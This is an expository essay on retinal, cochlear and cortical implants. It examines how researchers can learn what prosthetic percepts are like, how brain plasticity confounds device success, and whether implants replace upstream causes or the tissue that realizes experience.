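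Nerve stimulation does not automatically feel natural, even though the signal still travels through most of the usual pathway. Hobbs and colleagues cite studies in which biomimetic patterns, which imitate normal nerve activity, made it feel more natural and helped people control a prosthetic hand. The spinal cord and thalamus evidently do not turn an artificial burst of spikes into an ordinary touch on their own. Neither Wendelken and colleagues nor Hobbs and colleagues compared nerve and cortical stimulation in the same test, so it is not clear how much less natural touch feels when stimulation begins in the cortex.

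## How can anyone find out what a prosthetic percept is like?

Only the user has the percept, so researchers must rely on what the user says or does. This evidence can be misleading. Users may guess or accept a suggestion, as when a question implies that a light is moving. They may borrow a therapist's vocabulary because none of their own words fit. Their standards may also shift, so that "bright" means a weaker light in one session than in another.

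The table lists six methods, roughly from weakest to strongest. The stronger methods prevent more errors, but some answer a narrower question than what the percept is like.

| Method | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Free description | Suggestion, if the questions are open | Guessing, borrowed vocabulary, shifting standards |
| Fixed word list | Differences in wording between users and sessions | Guessing, suggestion, borrowed vocabulary |
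| Drawing | Borrowed vocabulary | Shifting standards, and qualities that nobody can draw |
| Forced choice with blank trials | Guessing, and suggestion about when a percept occurs | Uncertainty about how the percept looks or feels |
| Matching against an intact sense | Borrowed vocabulary, shifting standards | Suggestion, if the user knows what the researcher hopes for |
| User-controlled settings under blinding | Suggestion and, with a later recognition test, guessing | Shifting standards, if the user aims at a remembered sensation |

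The last two places are debatable, because a real sensation is a firmer standard than a memory.

### What retinal implant users described

For *What do blind people "see" with retinal prostheses?* (2021), Erickson-Davis and Korzybska collected free descriptions over two years from 16 implant users, 13 at a hospital in Paris and three at one in London. They interviewed the users and watched them train. The 11 men and five women were aged 45 to 80, and all had once had normal sight. Each had either Argus II or IRIS II, a similar implant with 150 electrodes from the French company Pixium Vision. Erickson-Davis and Korzybska also interviewed eight rehabilitation specialists and eight researchers from the two manufacturers.

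When Erickson-Davis asked the London users what a single electrode produced, they mentioned glitter, sparkles and red diamonds. One described "exploding, pink popcorn", and another cheese puffs that whizzed past. The Paris users mostly used their therapists' words, such as "flashes", "signals" and "flickering lights". They may have seen something plainer or simply borrowed the words. The study cannot show which, because the two groups also had different interviewers and spoke different languages.

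A fixed word list makes answers easier to compare, but it can force a percept into the wrong category. One user described his first phosphene as yellow half circles within circles, moving to the right. The therapist then asked whether it was as bright as the sun, a light bulb, a candle or a firefly, and gave him boards with cut-out shapes to feel. He said none of the shapes was quite right but chose a rod about 5 cm long. When the therapist repeated the stimulation, he chose a 2 cm shape and called the light dimmer. Either the percept or his way of fitting it to the list may have changed.

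Other sessions left more room for suggestion. One Paris user heard a beep with each pulse, so he knew when to expect something. He also asked whether a light could really be on the left, since his implant was on the right. Sometimes he saw things but was not sure they were the flashes. Some blind people see shifting lights or have visual hallucinations, so a faint phosphene can be hard to pick out.

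The manufacturers had advertised "useful vision" that would let people recognize outlines and simple shapes, but users described something far from restored sight. One woman said she put a car together "like a puzzle" from the bumper, bonnet and window, which reflected light differently. A man recognized a tree by finding a vertical line, then moving his head up to many small flashes, which he took to be leaves. Erickson-Davis and Korzybska call these learned associations a "lexicon of flashes". One user said artificial vision was "fundamentally different" from natural vision. All the users said the percepts had not changed over time, although they had become better at interpreting them.

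Every user found the device tiring, but some enjoyed it. They watched leaves shimmer, and one man wore it while skiing for the extra sensation, relying on his partner to guide him. The researchers suggest calling such devices a substitute for sight rather than a restoration of it. The percepts were still visual in some respects, since users saw light and could notice things at a distance.

The sample was small, and users were comparing the device with sight they had lost years before. But many hesitated to complain because they hoped to receive the next generation of implant, which makes their agreement that the vision was unlike natural sight more credible. This finding may not extend to PRIMA, whose users report smooth lines.

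Even accurate descriptions lose detail. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared how people described materials in words with how similar they judged the materials to look. The two agreed on broad categories but did not match item by item. People with ordinary sight and a shared language therefore cannot fully convey even a familiar appearance in words, and implant users have the added difficulty of describing an unfamiliar one.

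### Drawings and blank trials

Users can draw a phosphene without having a word for it. Beyeler and colleagues used felt shapes to check how accurately their Argus users drew, but this could not establish the size of the phosphenes, which had no definite distance. The users tried to draw the phosphenes as if at arm's length, but some seemed to be right in front of their faces. The computer also joined the ends of each touchscreen outline and filled it in, so the drawings did not record flicker, movement or texture.

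In a blank trial, the researcher delivers no current and asks the user whether anything appeared. The man who chose the rod-shaped board then answered ten such yes-or-no questions, some with stimulation and some without, and got all ten right. Someone guessing at random would do this about once in 1,024 attempts. Blank trials also reveal users who say "yes" too readily. Researchers can avoid this bias by asking which of two moments contained the stimulation, because the answer then doesn't depend on how sure users must be before they say "yes".

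Correct answers on an eye test may not show what the person sees. In these tests, implant users often have to say which way parallel lines run. One of the more successful users said of the lines, "It's not what you remember." He had learned to associate his percept with the word "linear" because he knew the pattern was supposed to look linear.

### Touch that users set for themselves

Matching avoids this problem by comparing the artificial sensation with a real one. Researchers have done this with hearing in single-sided deafness and with a poke to the hand. But it works only if the researcher can produce a sensation close enough to the percept. *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025) reports an alternative for people who lack a good comparison. Three men with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) adjusted the current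 to their own touch cortex until the sensation felt like a particular object.

A tablet showed a cat, an apple, a towel, a piece of toast or a key. When a man touched the picture with his left hand, current through three electrodes produced sensations in his right hand. Each electrode served a different part of the picture, so the sensation moved across his hand as he stroked the object. He could change four settings:

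- the strength of the current
- the pulse rate, between 20 and 150 pulses per second
- the size of the bursts at the start and end of contact
- how long each electrode stayed on after he had moved to the next part of the picture

Each setting had ten levels, which gives 10,000 combinations. The men changed the settings by moving cursors in two rectangles, without knowing which direction controlled which setting. The computer reassigned the directions at random before every trial, so the men could not return to a remembered position and had to choose by feel.

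At the end of each session, the researchers replayed that day's settings with a grey rectangle in place of the picture. The men said which of the five objects each sensation matched best, so they would be right about 20% of the time by guessing.

| Result | First man | Second man | Third man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on each sensation | 7.3 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Median satisfaction with the sensations | 68% | 91% | 85% |
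| Correct object on the same day | 36% | 37% | 22% |
| Correct object weeks later | 22% | 25% | 19% |

The first two men did better than chance on the same day. The third did not, even though he gave some of the most vivid descriptions. "I found the perfect apple," he said of one sensation, which he called smooth, curved and a little cool and wet. He was also almost certain of his answers in the replay test, whether they were right or wrong. A person can therefore be satisfied with a sensation, describe it richly and feel certain of recognizing it later, yet fail to do so.

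The researchers think it unlikely that the men simply made five sensations that were easy to tell apart, because they could easily have made them more distinct. The chosen settings also reflected the objects' properties. The first two men put a sensation in the right group 66% and 81% of the time for soft or hard, and 65% and 76% of the time for warm or cold. Guessing would be right about half the time.

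The men could get the same result by using a convention. A man who used stronger current for hard objects could later recognize "hard" without feeling hardness. The researchers acknowledge that the sensations did not necessarily feel cold, warm, soft or hard. The men more often confused objects with similar properties, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (0.30, p = 0.10). The test did not include random settings, which would have shown whether the men assigned objects just as consistently to sensations that nobody had designed.

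Three to seventeen weeks later, the researchers replayed 15 earlier settings for each man. All three performed at chance overall, even though they had just explored the sensations alongside the correct pictures. The settings a man chose for the same object varied more between sessions than within them. The sensations may have changed, or the men may have recognized a sensation on the first day partly because they remembered making it shortly before.

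The researchers tested the effect of vision in these later sessions. The men rated each sensation for properties such as softness and temperature, first with no picture and then with the picture they thought fitted best. Only the third man's ratings changed significantly, towards what one would expect of the pictured object. The second and third men rated more consistently with a picture, while the first man's consistency did not change. The pictures therefore contributed to the reports, most clearly those of the third man, who had not made recognizable sensations.

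The researchers argue that this is much like ordinary touch, because a person stroking a cat usually sees the cat too. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful prosthetic hand. The replays without a picture are better evidence of what the current contributes by itself, and they show a modest effect in two men on the day the men made the sensations.

### What a perfect match would establish

If a researcher presented an artificial touch and a real one in random order and the user could only guess which was which, that would be stronger evidence of a match than a similarity rating of ten out of ten. It would show that the person could not tell the two percepts apart at that time, and that a sensation with an electrical cause need not feel noticeably different from a natural one. The result might not last, because the percept or the person's ability to distinguish the two could change.

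Percepts that a person can't tell apart may also differ slightly. Suppose a person can notice a difference of 10 microamps on an electrode but nothing smaller. Currents of 50 and 58 microamps would feel the same, and so would 58 and 66, but the person could tell 50 from 66. If sensations that feel the same were always exactly the same, the sensations at 50 and 66 would have to be the same too. A user might therefore fail to notice a difference between artificial and real touch when comparing them directly, yet detect one by comparing each with a third sensation.

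A theory of consciousness might also count two matched percepts as different experiences. Integrated information theory, for example, identifies the quality of an experience with a causal structure in the physical substrate, so it would count percepts with different causal structures as different experiences even if the person could not tell them apart. A functionalist could reply that a difference with no possible effect on what a person notices, says or does is not a difference in experience. A match cannot settle this dispute, because both sides accept that the person finds the percepts alike. The same dispute affects whether reports could reveal an experience lost through replacement.

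Two people might each find that sounds heard through an implant perfectly match those heard through their normal ear, but this would not show that their percepts are alike, because their normal hearing might differ. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen describes a similar case from John Locke, in which two people both call tomatoes red and grass green, although a tomato looks to one of them as grass looks to the other.

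### Comparing many percepts at once

Researchers can also ask how each percept relates to many others. Most people judge turquoise to be more like green than red is, for example. Researchers collect similarity ratings for every pair in a set and treat the whole pattern as a measure of experience. A set of *n* percepts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 sensations need 190 ratings. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing two experiences is easier than describing one. The method needs little memory or vocabulary, and an implant user could include a tingle or flash that has no natural counterpart. The self-controlled touch study suggests a similar method, in which users group sensations that feel alike, whatever objects they were meant to represent.

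To compare two people's patterns, researchers could assume that the same stimulus gives both the same experience. But this would rule out from the start the possibility that one person's red is another's blue, as *Is my "red" your "red"?* points out. Its method therefore ignores the colours' names and finds the pairing that best preserves the similarities, by minimizing

*Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ*

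Here *Dᵢⱼ* is how different colours *i* and *j* seem to the first group, and *D′ₖₗ* is how different colours *k* and *l* seem to the second. *Γᵢₖ* is how strongly the method pairs colour *i* with colour *k*. If the groups share a structure, the method should pair red with red without being given that pairing.

Unsupervised alignment can reveal differences that a simple correlation misses. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, the judgements of people with typical and atypical colour vision correlated at 0.57, but the method paired only 7.53% of the colours correctly. Groups of people with typical colour vision did align. However, the University of Tokyo notes that comparisons between individuals have yet to be done, and a prosthetic percept belongs to an individual.

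Allen objects that people can share a structure of similarities without sharing the experiences. If colours formed an evenly spaced ring, for instance, one could flip the ring without changing any of the distances. An uneven structure would prevent this, but the method would still compare only the relations between colours. Supporters of the method appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a mathematical theorem that an object's relations to all other objects determine it up to an equivalence. Whether the theorem applies to experience is disputed, and no experiment can collect all the relations. Hendren and colleagues, who support integrated information theory, treat a matching structure as necessary for two experiences to be the same, but not as direct evidence that they are.

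Similarity ratings may also reflect something other than experience. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that models of basic colour signals can reproduce the ratings well, so the ratings cannot isolate the processes responsible for experience. They also reanalysed a study that had reported changes in colour similarity between childhood and adulthood. They reproduced those changes by adding random answers to adults' ratings, from 20% for simulated three-year-olds down to 5% for simulated twelve-year-olds, along with extra variation in each rating. On a four-point scale, errors mostly raise ratings near the bottom, so noise can make two different colours seem more alike.

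Implant users with faint or flickering percepts might also answer inconsistently, and researchers could mistake the inconsistency for a difference in experience. Asking users to rate the same pairs several times would show how much of the difference was noise.

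## How much of an implant's success is the brain adapting?

Users in Hanover called their implant's sound "clear" far more often after years of use than at first, and people with the PRIMA chip read better after months of training. Some of this improvement may come from plasticity, lasting changes in the nervous system's connections or responses caused by experience, loss or training.

### The confound

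Perception through an implant depends on both the signal the device sends and the tissue that receives it. Suppose someone understands speech well after two years with a cochlear implant. The electrodes may be giving the nerve nearly everything that hair cells would have given it, or the signal may be crude and the auditory system may have reorganized to make better use of it. Good speech understanding is consistent with both, so it doesn't show that the signal matches the natural one. If the auditory system has reorganized, living neurons are responsible for part of the success that seems to come from the device. The same problem arises when a device replaces a connection inside the brain.

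The best cochlear implant users understand speech almost normally in a quiet room, but Fallon (2007) describes their input as abnormal and in many ways impoverished, and attributes some of the gains in speech perception to changes within the auditory system. Clinicians often cannot tell how much of a gain comes from these changes and how much from the device. *Improvement of perceived cochlear implant sound quality through individualized psychoacoustic-based frequency fitting*, a case report from 2025, describes a person with two implants whose speech scores rose after clinicians matched the frequency settings to the pitches the person heard. Scores usually rise in the first few months anyway, so the researchers could not tell how much of the gain, if any, came from the new settings.

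### Learning to interpret the same percept

A user can become better at understanding a sound that has not changed. Dorman, Natale and colleagues tested five women with one implanted and one normal ear (*Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist*, 2022). The women's electrodes sent sound to nerve cells that normally respond to frequencies one to two octaves higher. Twice, about two years apart on average, the women matched a man's voice in the normal ear to the voice they heard through the implant.

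| Participant | Months of use at each test | Formants raised by (Hz) | Voice pitch raised by (Hz) | Called the sound "normal" at the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7, then 39 | 150, then 100 | 80, then 80 | Yes |
| 2 | 3, then 17 | 100, then 140 | 10, then 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 6, then 30 | 320, then 320 | 10, then 10 | Yes |
| 4 | 10, then 41 | 0, then 500 | 0, then 50 | No |
| 5 | 20, then 47 | 80, then 0 | 30, then 30 | Yes |

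Only the fifth woman's formants returned to normal, and her voice pitch stayed too high. Four of the women remembered the early sound as "chipmunk-like", and the second participant remembered it as "computer-like" and "metallic". Yet all but the fourth now called the sound "normal". Dorman and colleagues suspect that the altered voice had simply become familiar, because users hear it while looking at the speaker's face. Users of retinal implants similarly said that their percepts had stayed the same while they became better at interpreting them.

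The study was small, and the first matches came between three and 20 months after activation, so it would have missed any rapid change in the percept before then. The women's average speech score did not improve between the tests either, falling from 73% to 63%.

### Changes in the percept itself

There is some evidence that the pitch people hear from an electrode can change. Five people with very short electrode arrays compared the same electrode with tones in the other ear over two to five years. For three, the matching tone became lower, in two cases by more than two octaves, although hearing in the other ear had hardly changed. The pitch had moved towards the lower frequencies that the processor was sending to that electrode. Dorman and colleagues note that other researchers have found no such shift, and suggest that plasticity may be limited when there is a large mismatch between an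 electrode's original pitch and the frequencies sent to it. But the mismatch was also large in the people with very short arrays, so its size alone probably does not explain why the findings differ.

Users may also come to hear differences in pitch that they could not hear at first. When the pulses on one electrode speed up, the pitch rises, but only up to a limit. Carlyon, Guérit and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Chronic Stimulation and Stimulus Level on Temporal Processing*, measured this limit in nine adults on the day clinicians activated their implants and about two months later. It rose from 357 to 485 pulses per second on average. Some fast pulse trains that had sounded equally high would therefore now differ in pitch, which is a change in the percept and not just in how the person interprets it. In the seven participants who returned at six months, the limit had not changed significantly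 since the second test.

The researchers tested at a comfortable loudness each time, which took 1.7 decibels more current at two months than at first. In a separate group of experienced users, about this much extra current could raise the limit by an amount similar to the original participants' average gain. Carlyon and colleagues therefore retested six of the original participants after nine months with the original current, which now sounded softer. One had a clearly higher limit and another a clearly lower one. Four were better at telling slow pulse rates apart. The nervous system had probably changed in some of these people, but the extra current may explain much of the average gain.

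### A man who regained some natural sight

An implant can also coincide with recovery of the natural pathway it was meant to bypass. Alfaro and colleagues report that this happened to one of four people in the CORTIVIS trial, a 65-year-old man. A loss of blood supply had damaged his right optic nerve at the end of 2018 and his left six weeks later. He could not perceive light when surgeons put 100 electrodes into his visual cortex nearly four years after that.

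Two days after the operation, researchers were testing how much current he needed to see a phosphene when he said he could see lights and movement in front of him. They suspected he was seeing the spontaneous flashes that sometimes follow this kind of surgery. One of them then held out their arms in different positions, and he described each position correctly.

The researchers then tested his natural sight with the implant switched off. One set of tests measured whether he could detect light, locate it, tell two flashes apart and see which way something moved. He had scored below chance before surgery, but within a month he reached the top score on all four tests with either eye alone. He could later read large letters and words.

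His acuity also improved during the six-month trial, reportedly by 23 times with both eyes open. Eighteen months after surgeons removed the electrodes, it was still 11 times better than before. These multiples are uncertain because the researchers did not attempt the acuity test before surgery, when he could not see the screen.

Electrodes on his scalp recorded how the visual cortex responded to a changing checkerboard. The left eye's response grew stronger during the trial but arrived later than normal. The right eye's response remained weak, even though he could now see with that eye too. Some fibres in his left optic nerve had probably survived, because before surgery his left pupil reacted very slightly to light and the left eye produced a faint response in the cortex. None of the other three participants had any pupil reaction.

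Alfaro and colleagues consider several explanations:

- **Spontaneous recovery.** Many people regain some acuity after this kind of damage, but usually within weeks and rarely after more than three months.
- **Growth.** Stimulation may have released substances that keep neurons healthy and help them form connections.
- **Existing connections.** Stimulation may have reduced inhibition in the cortex, so that weak signals from the eyes began to have an effect.
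- **Training.** The man practised visual tasks for at least half an hour a day and was highly motivated.

Two days is little time for new fibres to grow or for training to work. A change in how the cortex responded to weak signals fits the sudden start better, though growth and training may have contributed later. Nobody received the electrodes without the current, so the surgery itself could also have played a part. If stimulation was the cause, the greatest improvement should be in the part of the visual field that the stimulated cortex serves, but the researchers did not test this. They did test him with the implant off. Without that check, they might have credited the device with what he saw through his own eyes.

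### What happens when cortex receives a new input

People who are born without a sense, or lose it early in life, often use the cortex that normally serves it for something else. For example, the visual cortex of people born blind becomes active when they read Braille. This raises the question of what kind of experience the reassigned tissue supports.

Hurley and Noë, in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, distinguish two outcomes. In cortical dominance, an area keeps its old kind of experience when its input changes. After an amputation, signals from the face can spread into the cortex that once served the arm, and some people then feel a touch on the face on the missing arm too. In cortical deference, the area takes on a kind of experience that fits its new input. When researchers disrupted the visual cortex of early-blind Braille readers with magnetic pulses, the readers made errors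 and reported missing or extra dots. The same pulses do not affect touch in sighted people.

Pitch in cochlear implants can be described in the same way. It is a case of dominance if a voice still sounds too high after three years, because the nerve cells keep their old pitch, and a case of deference if the pitch drifts towards the frequency the processor sends.

In the best-known animal example, researchers redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory part of the thalamus, which passed the signals to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed a map of the visual field and cells that responded most strongly to edges at particular angles. In some ferrets, the researchers rewired only one hemisphere and used the normal hemisphere to train the animals to respond differently to light and sound. When they showed a light to the rewired hemisphere alone, the ferrets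 responded as they had learned to respond to light.

The ferrets evidently treated the signal as visual, but this does not establish what they experienced. Hurley and Noë report that Ned Block raised this doubt with them, since the cortex might have changed its function without changing its kind of experience. They consider the Braille evidence stronger because people can describe what they feel.

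In a 2009 book, Noë concluded from the ferrets that experience can change while the neural activity beneath it stays the same. *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010), a blog post, objects that rewiring altered the internal structure of the auditory cortex. The new map and cell preferences support this objection. Hurley and Noë's joint paper is more cautious and allows that experience may still depend entirely on neural properties.

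### Seeing through the skin

Sensory substitution devices change what reaches a sense organ without changing any nerves. In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita began building systems that turned a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on a blind person's back or thigh. Users at first felt only the vibrations. With practice, sometimes after a few minutes, they reported perceiving objects at a distance in front of them, with one partly blocking another. They did so only if they controlled the camera themselves.

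Hurley and Noë explain this by the way sensations change with movement. The pattern an object makes on the skin grows as the user approaches it and moves right as the user turns left. Vision follows the same rules but ordinary touch does not, so on their account a person who masters these rules has an experience like seeing, although the signals still reach the touch cortex. They think dominance occurs when activity in the cortex is not tied to the person's movements in this way.

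It is debatable whether people who use a device that delivers a camera's picture to the tongue really see. Kiverstein and Farina, in *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, hold that skilled users still feel touch but that their perception is not merely tactile. They also describe an objection from the philosopher Andy Clark, who thinks plasticity can help explain the content of an experience, such as whether it is of an object at a distance, but does not show that the body or the surroundings are part of what realizes the experience.

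These cases count against the idea that each area of cortex has a fixed kind of experience. An area's inputs, its connections and the way a person uses it all help determine whether it supports sight or touch. A functionalist would expect this. A biological naturalist can accept it too, because the reorganized tissue is living cortex in every case, and can say that organization determines which experience living tissue has. In *Neural dominance, neural deference, and sensorimotor dynamics* (2007), Hurley separated the question of why neural activity comes with one quality rather than another, which plasticity bears on, from the question of why it comes with any experience at all.

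### Why age matters

Experience shapes neural circuits more easily during sensitive periods early in life than it does later. Hurley and Noë cite a study of eight blind people in which Braille activated the visual cortex both in those born blind and in those who had lost their sight at an average age of about eight. Other researchers found no such activity in people who had become blind in their mid-teens, and magnetic pulses to the visual cortex did not disturb their Braille reading.

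Experiments on cats show a similar effect in hearing. Neurons in cats that grow up with a cochlear implant can keep in step with faster pulses than neurons in cats that grow up deaf. The brain keeps some ability to adapt in adulthood, since stimulating adult cats deaf from birth can restore their neurons' ability to follow faster pulses.

Early implantation therefore tends to help users, but it makes their success harder to interpret. In *First results of electrode reimplantation* (2020), Roßberg, Timm and colleagues studied five people who became deaf before they learned to speak, received implants as children in the late 1990s and had them replaced in 2016 or later. The auditory cortex of such people develops with electrical stimulation, so their success mainly shows that a young brain can organize itself around that signal. In people deafened as adults, the cortex developed with signals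 from hair cells. If they hear well as soon as the implant is switched on, that is better evidence that its signal resembles the natural one.

Early blindness poses a further problem for cortical implants. If the visual cortex has come to support touch, stimulating it might produce a feeling of touch, or no conscious sensation, instead of a phosphene. This is one reason to doubt Musk's hope that Blindsight will give sight to people born blind.

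### How to limit the confound

If people are tested when their device is first switched on, their brains have had little time to adapt to it. Carlyon and colleagues began testing after participants had listened to speech for about ten minutes. They ran each test twice in the same session to measure improvement from practice alone, and the pitch limit hardly changed between the two runs. It rose significantly more between the end of that session and the start of the next. But the nervous system may already have changed during deafness, which had lasted decades for most participants.

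Switching between settings within a session also helps, because the cortex has little time to reorganize, so any difference comes mostly from the signal. For example, when Dorman's group turned off the deepest electrodes, the voice sounded higher. *Imaging-based frequency mapping for cochlear implants* extended this approach to daily life with a blinded trial that randomized the settings from day to day. People have adapted to their usual setting, though, so a better one may sound worse at first.

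A poor signal can also become harder to detect over time. *Longitudinal Correlation of Frequency-to-Place Mismatch and Postoperative Speech Perception Outcomes* (2026) reports that people with a larger pitch mismatch tended to recognize fewer single-syllable words and consonants. The link was strongest three months after activation, and the researchers suggest that later adaptation may reduce the harm. If so, people receiving signals of unequal quality could score equally well when tested after several years.

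Another control is to send the same pulse through the same electrode at intervals and record how the cortex responds. If the response changes, the tissue or its contact with the electrode has changed. *Changes in the auditory brain following deafness, cochlear implantation, and auditory training* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) recommends neural measures for assessing cochlear implants. Cortical recordings alone cannot show whether the percept changed or only the person's interpretation of it, so researchers would need to repeat the matching tests at the same time.

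Test stimulation inside the cortex can itself cause plasticity. Hu and colleagues describe animal experiments in which pulses timed to a neuron's own spikes appeared to change the strength of its connections. Researchers can limit this by keeping test sessions short and recording the cortex's response before and after each one.

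## Do implants replace the causes of experience or the tissue that realizes it?

When someone hears through a cochlear implant, living neurons do most of the processing, and they adapt as the user gains practice. An implant's value as evidence about whether experience requires living neurons therefore depends on which part of the process it replaces. It may replace part of the tissue that realizes the experience, or only an upstream cause, which is an event, such as activity in the retina, that leads to the experience without being part of it.

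### A test for causes and realizers

To find out whether an element is an upstream cause of an experience or part of what realizes it, one can change or remove the element while holding all later activity fixed. The element was an upstream cause if the experience stays the same, and part of the realizer if the experience changes. Suppose someone is looking at a green light, and a technician destroys the retina but keeps every fibre of the optic nerve firing as before. Hardly anyone would expect the green to vanish, so the retina would count as an upstream cause.

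De Graaf and Sack (2014), in *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, define a "prerequisite" of an experience in almost the same way, as brain activity that the experience needs in practice because the realizer does not arise without it. If the realizer did arise without it, the experience would still occur, unchanged. They suggest that a dream might contain the same experience as waking sight, although no light reaches the eye. They also distinguish the consequences of an experience, such as storing it in memory or preparing to report it, which the experience could occur without.

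Some neuroscientists say that neural activity causes experience, which suggests that experience is something beyond that activity. *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity* argues instead that the neural correlate of a conscious state is identical with that state. De Graaf and Sack leave the matter open. The test works on either view, because it looks for brain activity that is enough for the experience, whatever caused that activity.

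### Why nobody can carry it out yet

When researchers disable one part of a brain, they cannot keep the later activity that depends on it from changing. For example, a well-timed magnetic pulse to the early visual areas can stop a person from seeing a picture. De Graaf and Sack conclude that activity in these areas is more than a consequence of seeing, but the result does not show whether that activity is a prerequisite for seeing or part of what realizes it.

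Producing an experience by stimulating part of the brain doesn't show that this part realizes the experience, either. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, points out that the stimulated area may pass activity on to another area that does. This applies to every phosphene that a cortical implant produces.

Miller compares the brain activity that accompanies an experience to a tower in the game Jenga, from which players remove wooden blocks until it falls. Researchers could switch off one piece of activity after another until the experience disappears. The activity left just before that point would be the neural correlate of the experience. But this correlate could include activity that only provides input to what realizes the experience, or leave out redundant activity that helped realize it.

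Brains can also compensate for lost tissue. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, a 2026 study of mice, reports that silencing the primary visual cortex with a drug abolished all visual behaviour towards targets on the opposite side, but selectively killing its neurons with a toxin caused little blindness. The researchers suspect that other circuits compensated, so the second result alone could wrongly suggest that the healthy brain doesn't use the area.

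Miller's best proposal is to silence all the activity that goes with a particular experience, leave whatever keeps the person conscious in general, and then switch on one piece at a time. If the experience appears while only one piece is running, that piece is very probably part of the realizer. This would still not find the whole realizer, because switching on a redundant part when the experience is already present does not change it. No implant comes close to these conditions, since the rest of the user's brain stays active.

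### What each device replaces

Implants are only a partial test, because they work without an element but also change the activity that follows. If the user still has an experience of the same general kind, the element was not needed for that kind of experience. If the experience is different, as when a voice sounds cartoonish, the cause could be the missing element or the altered activity. The altered activity is the more likely cause of the cartoonish voice, because the pitch depends on which nerve cells fire.

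By this standard, hearing a sound does not require hair cells, and brainstem implants show that it does not require a working auditory nerve either. Retinal implants and light-sensitive gene therapy likewise show that seeing does not require rods or cones, and implants on the inner surface of the retina show that it does not require most of what bipolar cells do.

Cortical implants bypass the whole route from the sense organ to the cortex, but they don't replace any cortical neurons. Their current triggers spikes that would normally be triggered by signals from the thalamus, and living cells carry out the rest of the processing.

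The thalamus is a harder case, because cortical implants bypass it without removing it, and the cortex sends many fibres back to it. De Graaf and Sack think phosphenes from magnetic pulses suggest that many of the processing steps below the cortex are unnecessary for experience, unless feedback from the cortex to those lower structures turns out to be important.

Some evidence links activity below the cortex to experience. Pereira, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings*, recorded from neurons in the thalamus and the subthalamic nucleus, another deep structure, in patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients felt about half of the weak vibrations applied to their palms. Of 35 neurons, eight fired differently depending on whether the patient felt the vibration. The patients waited for a signal before answering,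 so the difference did not come from the act of speaking. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, describe parts of the thalamus as an apparent gate through which signals reach consciousness, but say that more research is needed to establish whether this activity is part of the neural correlate of consciousness or only precedes or follows it. Results from cortical implants cannot settle this question while the user's thalamus still works.

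The devices show that some hearing, sight and touch can occur without working receptor cells. They also show that an experience need not be caused in the normal way, by light or sound reaching a sense organ and a signal travelling inwards from there. The neurons that a device stimulates need not fire with natural timing either, although their timing can affect what the experience is like.

These devices all work by making the user's own neurons fire, and those neurons then do whatever the experience requires. The devices therefore do not show that the later cortex could be non-biological.

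### From the ear inwards

Devices have bypassed the hair cells, then the auditory nerve and, for sight, the whole route from the eye to the cortex, and an experience remained each time. One might still infer by induction that experience would probably also remain if a device replaced the cortex itself.

But supporters of substrate dependence also expect the earlier steps to succeed, because they claim that the tissue that realizes experience must have particular physical features, not that its causes must. By definition, replacing an upstream cause leaves the experience intact as long as the replacement produces the same later activity. Similarly, synthetic adrenaline speeds up a heart just as the body's own does, but the evidence that a metal pump can do the work of heart muscle comes from artificial hearts, not from synthetic adrenaline.

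A little probability makes the point more exact. Let *q* be the probability that the part a device replaces belongs to the realizer. Assume that the device does its job well and contains no living material. If substrate independence is true, the experience survives wherever the part belongs. If substrate dependence is true, it survives only if the part is upstream, which has probability 1 − *q*. A success therefore changes the odds in favour of substrate independence as follows:

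*new odds = old odds × 1 / (1 − q)*

For hair cells, *q* might be 1%, so one success would multiply the odds by about 1.01, and five independent successes by about 1.05. If a device replaced tissue that had a 90% chance of belonging to the realizer, one success would multiply the odds by 10. These figures are illustrative, but they show why many successes at the edge of the nervous system are weaker evidence than one success at its centre.

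The early steps still have some value, because nobody knows exactly where the upstream causes end, and each success counts against any theory on which the replaced tissue realizes the experience or is a necessary part of what does. If engineers kept replacing parts until no living tissue that could realize the experience was left, the series would become strong evidence that experience doesn't depend on living neurons. But cortical implants are not the next step in such a series, because they stimulate the cortex without replacing it.

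### Is the early visual cortex part of the realizer?

The value of cortical implants as evidence depends partly on which tissue realizes experience. If the primary visual cortex is upstream of that tissue, an electrode there sends it a signal, much as a cochlear implant does. If the primary visual cortex is part of that tissue, the electrode causes unnatural firing within it, and the person still sees something.

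Theories disagree about where the neural correlate of consciousness is. Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued that the primary visual cortex is unlikely to be part of it. Victor Lamme and colleagues hold that this area becomes crucial for consciousness when it receives feedback from later areas. Other theories give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

Experiments with magnetic pulses favour a role for feedback. A pulse over V5, a later visual area that responds to movement, can make people see moving phosphenes. Researchers added a second pulse over the early visual cortex, too weak to produce a phosphene on its own. The moving phosphenes weakened or disappeared when this pulse came after the V5 pulse, but not when it came before. Feedback from V5 therefore seems necessary for this experience, but the early cortex could still be either a prerequisite for it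 or part of the tissue that realizes it.

Mazzi and Savazzi (2019), in *The Glamor of Old-Style Single-Case Studies in the Neuroimaging Era*, argue against including the primary visual cortex in the tissue that realizes visual experience, citing a woman known as SL. A stroke had completely destroyed this area in her left hemisphere, leaving her blind in her right visual field. Yet she reported some visual experience of things shown there in a considerable number of trials. Magnetic pulses to her left parietal cortex, which lies above and in front of the visual areas, gave her phosphenes that she rated much as healthy people rated theirs.

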